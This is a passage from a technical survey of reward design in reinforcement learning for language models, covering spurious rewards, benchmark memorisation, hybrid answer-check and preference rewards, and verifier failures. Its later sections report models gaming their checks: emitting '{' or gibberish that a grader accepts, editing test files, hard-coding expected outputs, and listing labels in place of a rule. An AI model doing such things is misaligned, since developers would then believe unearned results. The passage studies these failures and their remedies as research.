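Rewards assigned by coin flip contain no information about correctness, but they produced almost three-quarters of the gain from the real answer key. The effect seldom carried over to other model families. OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct labels, and most Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models stayed level or got worse under spurious rewards. Correct labels also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed Qwen's score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

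GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so rewards assigned by coin flip should raise a response's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues suggest that the clip upsets this balance. A token with a probability of 90% cannot become a fifth more likely, so it never reaches the clip's upper limit. If its probability falls by more than a fifth, the clip blocks further penalties but still lets rewards raise it. Tokens that are already likely therefore tend to become more likely.

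One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code in its reasoning without running it. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code to 90% or more. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, more than two-thirds of the gain from training with coin-flip rewards.

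### Memory, low baselines and model strength

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's training data included MATH-500 problems. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. The corresponding rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the LiveMathBench problems released in 2025 word for word.

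They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Accurate rewards improved Qwen steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Arithmetic drills may not draw on the same habits as competition problems, so this test alone does not prove that memory explains all the results on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also supports the memory explanation, and argues that particular layers of the network cause the switch from reasoning to memorised answers.

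A low starting score explains some of the gain. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format makes the untrained Qwen model less accurate, and that much of the apparent improvement only restores the score the model gets without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should be credited with better reasoning only if it at least beats better prompting, which requires no training.

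Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked that dataset with language models and by hand, and removed the 16.4% whose supposedly wrong answers were correct or might have been. Training on the remaining wrong labels gave MATH-500 accuracy 9.0 points lower than training on correct labels, and no higher than rewarding the answer's format.

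They also used random numbers as the answer key, which pushed accuracy below that of the untrained model. This is consistent with the coin-flip result, since a random number from 1 to 1,000 seldom matches any response, while a coin flip rewards half of all responses regardless of their content.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that either the clip or memory explains the gains from random rewards. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the clip affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved when they switched it off. Random rewards also raised a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500, before the unclipped run became unstable. They argue that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most responses are already correct.

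That argument explains steadier training better than rising accuracy, because in their own equations the average push towards correct answers is zero when rewards are coin flips. The Llama result does not rule out memorization either, since Chen and colleagues note signs of contamination in both the original Llama model and the model used to train it. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) gives stronger evidence against a purely memory-based explanation, reporting that such effects also occur on uncontaminated reasoning tasks if the model is already good at them.

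In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The cause of these gains is still disputed, but a rise in Qwen's MATH-500 score is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

Publishing the training data makes such problems easier to find but does not prevent them. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a public RLVR dataset whose developers removed overlaps with the model's earlier training data, so that leaked tests would not distort results. Yet *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that another of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the problems in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. The model's ZebraLogic score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, probably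 because it trained on the test problems.

### How far correct rewards raise accuracy

A spurious reward can serve as a control, much like swapping the winners and losers in preference pairs. Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, which was 7.7 points more than random rewards and 15.3 more than the format reward. Zhu and Kang's gap of 9.0 points between correct and truly wrong labels is in the same range. The information in the answer key therefore explains roughly a quarter to a half of the gain.

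Gains in other model families are easier to attribute to the answer key. Lanchantin and colleagues used GRPO to raise Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's MATH-500 score by almost 11 points, and Shao and colleagues found that the same model gained only from informative rewards.

Correct rewards can also improve a model beyond making its usual answers more consistent. On the new arithmetic problems, Qwen's average reward after training was higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Zhu and Kang measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Training on correct labels raised pass@k at every k they tested. Training on wrong labels raised it only for a single attempt and lowered it by up to 6.1 points for multiple attempts, so the model became more consistent but solved fewer problems overall.

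The broadest recent results come from *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, in which researchers at Meta and two universities trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 248,000 problems whose answers are equations, matrices and other expressions, and used a strong language model to check responses against the reference answers. Accuracy rose by 7 to 18 points on a new benchmark of such problems. Accuracy also rose by 12 to 25 points on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, although the training problems had no answer options.

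The gains of 7.5 to 17.5 points on AIME 2024 deserve less weight because three of the four models belong to the Qwen family, and Wu and colleagues found signs that Qwen models had memorised some of that test's problems. The fourth, OctoThinker-8B, gained about 15 points on the new benchmark, so the improvement is not limited to Qwen models. Three of the four were base models without instruction training, and some of their improvement probably came from learning to finish a solution and state the answer clearly.

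## Combining answer checks with preference rewards

When an answer key is the only source of reward, a clear explanation earns nothing extra, and GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if every response to it is wrong. Adding a preference score can fix both problems because it can distinguish between responses that the key scores the same. But if developers combine the two signals in a way that lets a high preference score make up for a wrong answer, training can again reward wrong answers, which the key alone prevented.

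In the formulas below, $v$ is 1 if the answer passes the correctness check and 0 if it fails, and $s$ is the score from a reward model or another judge of quality.

### Adding the scores

The simplest design is a sum,

$$r = a\,v + s,$$

in which a correct answer earns a bonus of $a$ points. A wrong answer beats a right one whenever its lead in $s$ is greater than $a$. Suppose the bonus is 10 points. For the film review, the policy writes a correct label with a dull explanation that scores −2, and a wrong label with a vivid explanation that scores 9. The correct response earns 8 points in total and the wrong one earns 9.

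A lead of 11 points is possible because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't limit the size of the scores. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained only on a mathematics reward model's scores. On problems whose answers are hard to check automatically, the average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. On problems with easily checked answers, the same reward model caused no collapse, and accuracy levelled off at about 80%.

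While developing Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues tested adding a reward model's scores to a 10-point answer check. They trained on GSM8K with and without the scores, at six strengths of the KL penalty. The check alone gave higher accuracy on GSM8K, and they advise developers to leave the scores out. However, their starting model had already learned from preferences through DPO. Developers may also want the scores to make solutions clearer, which accuracy on GSM8K does not measure.

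Tao and colleagues also tried weighted sums of the answer check and the reward model's score, giving the check a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was between 55.9% and 58.7%, compared with 58.3% for the check alone. No weight clearly improved accuracy, even though this reward model had learned from correct and incorrect solutions instead of people's preferences.

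### Adding checks to a preference score

On general requests, which have no answer key, developers can start from the preference score and add whatever checks apply. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a system of this kind called RewardAgent. Its reward is

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, s(x,y) + \sum_{i\in A_x} w_i\,a_i(x,y),$$

where each $a_i$ is the result of one check and $A_x$ is the set of checks that a language model selects for request $x$. The first available check covers facts. A language model lists the factual claims on which two responses differ, gathers evidence about them and scores each response. The second covers explicit instructions, such as length limits, for which a language model writes and runs small Python tests. The researchers set every weight to 1, so whether a preference score can outweigh a failed check depends on the reward model's scale.

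With GPT-4o mini running the checks, average accuracy on three reward-model benchmarks rose from 56.5% to 72.5%. On the hard chat pairs of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, it rose from 34.6% to 60.2%. Replacing both checks with direct scores from GPT-4o mini removed most of the gain, so that part came from the checking procedure and not just from consulting a second model. Web searches lowered the average slightly, to 70.3%, perhaps because they returned irrelevant material.

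Peng and colleagues then used the scores to choose DPO pairs from a 7-billion-parameter model's own responses to 20,000 requests. This time they ran the checks with small open models.

| Training pairs chosen by | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| Preference score alone | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 |
| Preference score plus checks | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 |

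Training on the preference score alone lowered the model's score on TriviaQA's factual questions by 3.2 points. Adding the answer checks prevented that drop but raised the score only half a point above the original. This is plausible because choosing among a model's own responses can discourage false statements more easily than it can supply missing facts. The model improved more on IFEval, whose constraints a program can test exactly.

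### Ranking within right and wrong answers

The mixed version of RLLR also used a sum, but it capped the label score. To guarantee that right answers stay ahead of wrong ones, developers have to limit the preference score instead. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, do this with the reward

$$r = \sigma(0.5\,s) + v - 1.$$

The logistic term stays between 0 and 1, so correct answers receive a reward between 0 and 1, and wrong answers receive one between −1 and 0. A correct answer with a poor reward-model score of −4 receives 0.12, while a wrong answer with an excellent score of 4 receives −0.12. The reward model therefore affects only how answers rank within the correct group and within the wrong group.

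Yang and colleagues trained this reward model on about 618,000 problems with six solutions each. They used the answer key to mark solutions as positive or negative, so this model did not learn from people's preferences either. Its score estimates correctness and may also reflect the quality of the reasoning.

The finished 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.6% on MATH and the 72-billion-parameter model 85.9%. These results reflect the whole development process, including new pretraining data and supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show how much the combined reward contributed.

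GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so training can make a correct answer less likely even when every correct answer has a higher reward than every wrong one. Suppose a group has two correct answers with a score of 4, one correct answer with a score of −4, and one wrong answer with a score of 4. Their rewards are 0.88, 0.88, 0.12 and −0.12, and the average is 0.44. The third answer is correct, but its reward is below the average, so training makes it less likely.

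Tao and colleagues use narrower ranges in their method, HERO. It first splits the responses to a prompt into those that pass the check and those that fail. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $u$ is the rescaled score, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1-\beta_H + 2\beta_H u & \text{if the answer passes,}\\ -\alpha_H + 2\alpha_H u & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

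The researchers set both limits to 0.05 for easily checked problems, so correct answers receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05 and wrong ones between −0.05 and 0.05. In the group of four above, the plain correct answer would now receive 0.95, above the group's average of 0.75, so training would reinforce it.

### What HERO gained from ranking wrong answers

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on three sets of 2,000 problems. The first number in each cell is average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers, and the second is the average on two benchmarks that need a language model to compare answers. Before training, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1.

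| Training problems | Reward model alone | Check alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Half of each | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO did best in every cell and also led by about 2 to 6 points with a second model, OctoThinker-8B. The figures for the reward model alone need some caution because its results on all four easily checked benchmarks are identical in the last two rows, which suggests a copying error. The figures also don't show the collapse that the researchers describe elsewhere for the same kinds of problem, so they may come from checkpoints saved before the collapse.

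Part of HERO's advantage over the rule-based check comes from that check's strictness. With training on the easily checked problems, replacing the rule-based check with a general language model's verdicts raised the score on the second pair of benchmarks from 57.1 to 62.5. That is more than half of the improvement needed to match HERO's 66.3, and it was achieved without any graded score.

The rest seems to come largely from ranking wrong answers. Giving wrong answers graded rewards, while giving every correct answer the same reward, raised the average on easily checked benchmarks from 59.4 to 61.4 and accuracy on the harder-to-check test from 62.2 to 68.4. An answer that fails the check may contain mostly sound reasoning, or even be correct in a form the check does not recognise, and the reward model can move the policy towards such answers.

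When every answer in a group is wrong, the reward model alone determines what the policy learns, which can also move the policy towards persuasive mistakes. Suppose the reward model scores four wrong answers 1, 2, 3 and 6. HERO turns these scores into rewards of −0.05, −0.03, −0.01 and 0.05. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which gives the top answer an advantage of +1.60. That is nearly as large as the +1.73 that a correct answer receives when two answers out of eight are correct. A smaller $\alpha_H$ would not help, because it would shrink the rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor.

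HERO's results suggest that this is worthwhile with a reward model trained to recognise correct mathematics. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the model had a median 92% chance of scoring a random right answer above a random wrong one, although it did little better than guessing in about one group in seven. A reward model trained on people's choices could do much worse, and neither HERO nor Qwen2.5-Math tested one. Their results therefore give little evidence about whether combining the signals improves explanations, which was the first reason for doing it.

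### A separate reward for each kind of prompt

Developers can avoid the choice of formula by never giving both rewards to the same response:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} v(x,y) & \text{if the prompt has a checkable answer,}\\ s(x,y) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

*Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) describes a system that combines answer checks with preference rewards for a model with 196 billion parameters. Programs check logic, code and instruction following, and language models check answers in science and mathematics. For open-ended prompts, a generative reward model estimates the probability that a response would be preferred to a fixed reference response, and that probability is the reward. Each round of training uses 4,096 responses, either 16 for each of 256 reasoning problems or eight for each of 512 preference prompts.

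The preference reward also has safeguards. The reward model lowers its confidence in long responses, and a response gets zero reward if it contains invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language. While the reward model is being trained, a second model reduces its reward if it reaches the right choice through faulty reasoning. In a 200-step test, adding the second model improved the policy by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

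When the rewards are separate, a persuasive explanation earns no reward on a checkable prompt, so it cannot make up for a wrong answer. Both kinds of training still change the same weights, so preference training can harm results on checkable tasks. DeepSeek's developers limited this risk by keeping their preference stage short. Separate rewards also do not close the first gap, because the film review has a checkable label and its explanation would still go ungraded.

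*Step 3.5 Flash* reports that reinforcement learning raised scores by 3.2 points on a test of olympiad mathematics and by 6.1 points on programming-contest problems. Those gains come from training with verifiable rewards, so they do not measure the effect of the preference prompts.

### Multiplying by resemblance to good examples

A product can grade the explanation and still give nothing to a wrong answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use the reward

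$$r = v\,D,$$

where $D$ is a number between 0 and 1 from a discriminator, a model that estimates whether a response came from a set of demonstrations or from the policy. The discriminator and the policy train together. If the policy overuses some habit, the discriminator learns to recognise it, and responses with that habit earn less.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to repair faulty Python programs, with human repairs as demonstrations. Training on the product of the unit-test result and the discriminator's score raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as training on the tests alone. The model trained only on the tests tended to rewrite whole programs, against its instructions, while the model trained on the product made small edits like those of human programmers. A model trained on the discriminator's score alone also made small edits but became no more accurate.

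In a story-writing experiment, a language model's verdict replaced the answer check. Training on the product raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the verdict alone gave a slightly higher rate, but over half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human ones. When the discriminator read full stories, it relied on their length, and the policy's responses swung between long and short. Training was steadier when the discriminator read summaries of plot, style and tone instead.

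The third experiment used a check that the model could manipulate. In Countdown-Code, a model has to combine several numbers to reach a target. It returns both its solution and the file that tests the solution, so it can pass by editing the test. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini instead of people, and 10% of them contained edited tests.

Training on the check alone led the model to abandon the arithmetic and edit the tests. The tampering rate stayed above 96% at every KL penalty strength the researchers tried. When the model was trained on the product instead, tampering appeared briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. This was close to the result of training on a check the model could not edit.

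Adding $D$ to the check did not work nearly as well as multiplying. If honest attempts get a discriminator score of 0.5 and tampered ones get 0.02, a policy that always tampers averages 1.02 under the sum, while an honest policy that is right 20% of the time averages 0.70. Under the product, the averages are 0.02 and 0.10, so the honest policy gets more reward. This protection depends on demonstrations that are mostly honest and on a discriminator whose input shows the tampering. Here the input included the edited test file. Damani and colleagues do not claim that the method will always prevent reward hacking.

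### How much accuracy a good style can offset

The designs can be compared by how much a high style score can make up for wrong answers. Suppose a polished response has a style score of 0.88 and a plain one has 0.12. For HERO, polished responses receive the top of each range and plain responses the bottom. The last column gives the accuracy at which a policy that always writes polished responses earns the same average reward as one that is always right but plain.

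| Design | Wrong but polished | Right but plain | Accuracy needed to tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with double weight on style, $v+2s$ | 1.76 | 1.24 | None |
| Qwen2.5-Math's reward | −0.12 | 0.12 | 24% |
| HERO with limits of 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 90% |
| Product | 0 | 0.12 | 14% |
| Separate rewards, checkable prompt | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Only the sum can reward a wrong answer more than a right one. Under the ordered rewards and the product, a policy can still raise its average reward by giving up accuracy for polish, because polish raises the reward for correct answers. As with the hackable film-review reward, the danger is greatest when polish is easier to learn than correctness.

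When preference scores are confined to a narrow range, a model gains little by sacrificing correctness for a higher score. Tao and colleagues found that a limit of 0.05 worked best on easily checked problems. A wrong answer can still be strongly reinforced when every answer in its group is wrong. Developers can prevent this by setting the preference term to zero in such groups, but they would then lose the training signal on the hardest problems, where HERO's ranking of wrong answers can help most.

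## When the answer check is wrong or can be gamed

Any reward that puts correctness first depends on a verifier, the program or model that decides whether a response is correct. A verifier can accept wrong responses (false positives) or reject correct ones (false negatives). Replacing a reward model with a verifier therefore moves the mismatch from people's judgements to the code that compares answers, the test cases or the grading model.

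### Strict rules and gullible models

Rule-based answer checks can reject correct answers even in mathematics, where most problems have one short answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, collected 8,000 responses to problems from four training datasets and had GPT-4o label which ones matched the reference answer. Its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. When the three rule-based verifiers they tested accepted an answer from a strong reasoning model, they were right more than 99% of the time, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. Fixed rules can fail to recognise that 3 hours is 180 minutes, or that an angle of 0.5π is 90°.

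Rule-based verifiers missed more correct answers on harder material. They accepted 78% of correct answers on the most challenging of the four datasets, and one verifier accepted only 47% on a set of general science questions. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match.

A language model can recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form, so Huang and colleagues built a hybrid checker. Rules check each answer first, and a small language model re-examines any that the rules reject. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used GPT-4o to check whether the rewards were deserved.

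| Verifier | Best average on six mathematics benchmarks | Agreement with GPT-4o during training |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0 | Close throughout |
| Rules, then a general 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3 | Close throughout |
| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned to check answers | 55.6 | Broke down after about 450 steps |

Before policy training, the fine-tuned model looked like the best choice. It recovered 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, compared with 49% for the general model, and its acceptances were more often right. During training, the policy began to output a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the fine-tuned model accepted. The reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o judged fewer answers correct and benchmark scores fell. The earlier test missed this weakness because it used only ordinary attempts at the problems.

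Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of worthless answer on a range of verifiers. The fine-tuned verifier accepted empty symbols 29.5% of the time, and the general verifier accepted them 23.6% of the time. No policy had exploited the general verifier in training, and the researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. A training run without hacking is therefore poor evidence that a verifier is safe with a stronger policy.

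Verifiers that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. One of them, xVerify-3B, accepted about 1% or less of the worthless answers in each of the six main categories. When the researchers trained a policy against it, the reward stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's assessment.

### Random mistakes and repeatable ones

A verifier's error rate does not determine how much harm it does. Suppose it rejects a fraction $n$ of correct responses and accepts a fraction $m$ of wrong ones, both at random. A policy with accuracy $A$ then earns an average reward of

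$$(1-n)A + m(1-A) = m + (1-n-m)A.$$

If $n$ is 14% and $m$ is 1%, each extra point of accuracy raises the reward by 0.85 points. The most accurate policy still gets the highest reward, so random errors weaken the signal without reversing it.

Repeatable errors are more dangerous because the policy can learn to trigger them. If a verifier always accepts "{" as an answer, $m$ is no longer fixed. It starts near zero, when the policy rarely writes "{" alone, and reaches 100% when the policy writes nothing else.

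Experiments from 2026 mostly fit this distinction, according to the survey in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026). Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that training tolerated random error rates of up to 15%. When Egashira and colleagues introduced systematic errors on arithmetic problems, the results ranged from slower learning to complete collapse, and the overall error rate did not predict the outcome. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that random false negatives did more damage than random false positives on GSM8K, which the formula does not explain.

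### How reward rises while correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses how accepted errors spread. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, which is also the average reward, and let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct response, the policy's accuracy is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 50% to 70% while $q$ rises from 10% to 40%, the average reward rises by 20 percentage points, but accuracy falls from 45% to 42%.

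Writing $\dot p$ and $\dot q$ for rates of change during training, accuracy falls when

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p.$$

The left-hand side is the accuracy lost as accepted responses shift towards errors, and the right-hand side is the accuracy gained as the verifier accepts more responses overall.

Whether the wrong share grows depends on how the policy's weights link different responses. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases that log-probability. Moya and colleagues prove that, in an idealised model of training with very small steps, the wrong share grows exactly when

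$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive when learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also makes the policy prefer accepted errors to correct responses. It can also be negative, which counteracts the growth of accepted errors. The second term is never negative. If the gradients stay the same, it increases with $q$ because accepted errors receive more of the reward as they become more common, so their growth can accelerate.

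For a policy with three possible responses, one of each kind and each with its own adjustable weight, the condition reduces to $2q - 1 > 0$. The share of errors among accepted responses then grows only if it is already above half. A language model uses the same weights for all its responses, which can lower that threshold. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues with shared features, accuracy improved when errors began at 10% of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they began at 30%, and fell throughout when they began at 50%.

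### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that studying the training logs alone cannot guarantee that a developer will find wrong responses that the verifier accepted, even if the logs contain every prompt, response, reward and weight update. The verifier could give the same rewards in a case where all accepted responses are correct and in a case where some are wrong. Training would then proceed identically and leave the same logs in both cases, so an alarm that depends only on the logs would go off equally often.

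The same reasoning applies to repairs. An update that shifts probability from some accepted responses to others helps if the first group is wrong and harms if the second group is wrong. No method can guarantee an improvement in both cases without more information about which responses are correct. A KL penalty adds no such information because it depends only on the policy and the reference model.

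These proofs assume that every labelling consistent with the verifier is possible. Anyone who reads the responses and knows that "{" does not solve an equation can rule out most of those labellings. That knowledge is extra information about correctness, as is a second check by GPT-4o, so the proofs don't show that hacking is undetectable in practice.

The analysis also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response, which is unrealistic for the rule-based mathematics verifiers. Suppose 40% of responses are correct and accepted, 10% are correct but rejected, and 10% are wrong but accepted. If training halves the accepted errors to 5% and raises accepted correct responses to 45%, but eliminates the rejected correct ones, accuracy still falls from 50% to 45%. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees about total correctness do not cover this case. Their condition for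 when the share of wrong responses grows still applies to accepted responses.

### Auditing some of the accepted responses

The proposed remedy is to audit accepted responses to check whether they are actually correct. Training then adds a correction that makes the audited errors less likely, after removing any part of the correction that would change how fast overall acceptance rises. If the verifier accepts every correct response, any probability the correction takes from accepted errors must therefore go to correct responses. The proof requires that the audits cover all the errors the policy produces and that the correction be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward for them.

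To test the method, the researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that ended in the right two digits but began with wrong ones, so copying the hint earned full reward.

| Training | Test responses that were correct |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
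| GRPO, auditing a quarter of accepted responses | 95.2% |
| GRPO, auditing all accepted responses | 97.2% |

With GRPO alone, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses. The result with partial audits matters most, because a developer who could audit every response could use the audits as the reward. But the test was favourable, because the main shortcut was to copy the hint, the researchers had deliberately taught the model to do this beforehand, and the audits contained no mistakes. Auditing a quarter of responses would be less likely to catch an error that is rare or takes many forms.

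### Edited tests and lists of labels

Controlled experiments can measure hacking directly if researchers hide a correct check from the policy. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) created an arithmetic task that a model can pass by editing the task's files. They trained eight models directly with RLVR, and only two learned to cheat.

The results changed when the researchers added a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning, using 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the tests, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated before reinforcement learning but cheated on 96% of problems afterward. Llama 3.1 8B had the same fine-tuning and almost never cheated, so the starting model also matters.

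Cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems. Of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests on the HumanEval benchmark, a monitoring model classed 38% as cheating, up from 3%. The cheating there typically took a different form, such as copying expected outputs from the visible tests into the program.

A policy can also exploit a verifier without editing any files. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. The verifier accepted these lists because it checked only whether an answer gave every train the right label.

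To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked each answer again. A real rule still works after the change, but a list of the old names fails. They found such lists in answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were all trained with RLVR, but none in answers from the models trained without it. They found 40 lists in the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half. GPT-5-mini produced no lists at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

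These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so a controlled experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model with different verifiers. A growing share of the answers accepted by the label-only verifier failed after the trains were renamed, but that share stayed close to zero when the verifier itself renamed the trains during training. The experiment covers only one kind of logic puzzle, but it shows that a better verifier can remove the incentive to cheat.

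Developers can also look for weaknesses in the verifier before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this with fuzzing, a standard way of finding software bugs with large numbers of unusual inputs. It warns, for example, about code verifiers that run only the visible tests or treat printed output as proof of correctness. Widely used tests have such faults. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an audit by Rajan in which 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, accepted an incorrect repair.

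### Penalties for known shortcuts

If developers know a shortcut, they can penalize it. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for passing by cheating from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. All three penalties brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating below 20%, and its true success rate kept improving. A program can apply such a penalty by comparing the files before and after, without needing the right answer. Strict instructions against editing the tests also stopped the cheating, but the model's true success rate fell to zero.

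Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of problems, more than with any other repair. Removing the examples requires a correct check, but developers need to run it only once on a fixed dataset.

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, propose combined penalties for multiple-choice medical questions. Their reward is

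$$R = R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}.$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. $P_{\text{answer}}$ penalises reasoning that resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", which suggest the model stated its choice without working it out. $P_{\text{structural}}$ penalises long passages before the reasoning section.

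The table compares models trained with and without the penalties. The violation rate is the share of responses showing either behaviour.

| Model and test | Accuracy, without → with | Violations, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, similar questions | 41% → 42% | 11% → 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, new dataset | 20% → 15% | 32% → 36% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, similar questions | 34% → 40% | 23% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, new dataset | 19% → 19% | 45% → 20% |

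The penalties helped Qwen but made Llama worse on the new dataset. The researchers trained on 1,000 questions and tested on only 200 from each dataset, so small differences mean little. They also measured violations with the same kind of phrase matching and word count that they used for the penalties, so a model could lower its violation rate by rephrasing a premature answer without reasoning any better. Composite penalties are therefore a plausible way to fix specific, easily detected habits, but the evidence so far that they improve reasoning is weak.

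### Right answers with wrong reasons

Even a check that is always right about the final answer doesn't test how the model reached it. Arunkumar and colleagues studied this with access-control policies, which allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the type of tool. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features justify each decision. This meant the researchers could score a model's explanations without relying on human opinion.

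Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model's explanations scored 0.731 out of 1. Rewarding accurate reasons raised the score to an average of 0.871, while rewarding only the correct decision produced a score of 0.714, close to the starting point. The model already got the decisions right, so nearly every response earned full reward and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

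Checking the explanation badly did more harm. One verifier rewarded the model for citing enough features to settle the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite more features, in one case eight when only three mattered. Its reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. In ten repeat runs with other software and model settings, training with this verifier always produced worse explanations than training with the exact reward. The loss clearly exceeded the statistical uncertainty in seven of them, but was less than half as large as in the original experiment.

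A verifier made from a language model did no measurable harm, with a final score of 0.865, but the researchers trained only one model with it. Before training, they measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. This helped predict which verifiers would do harm, but not how much.

### Why a binary reward favours guessing

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that admitting ignorance is then never the best choice. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so training and evaluation can both encourage guessing.

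A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a model is right with probability $c$ and loses $k$ points for an error, guessing has an expected reward of $c-k(1-c)$. This is greater than zero only if

$$c > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1, guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to include the threshold in each question, so that the model has an explicit rule for when to answer.

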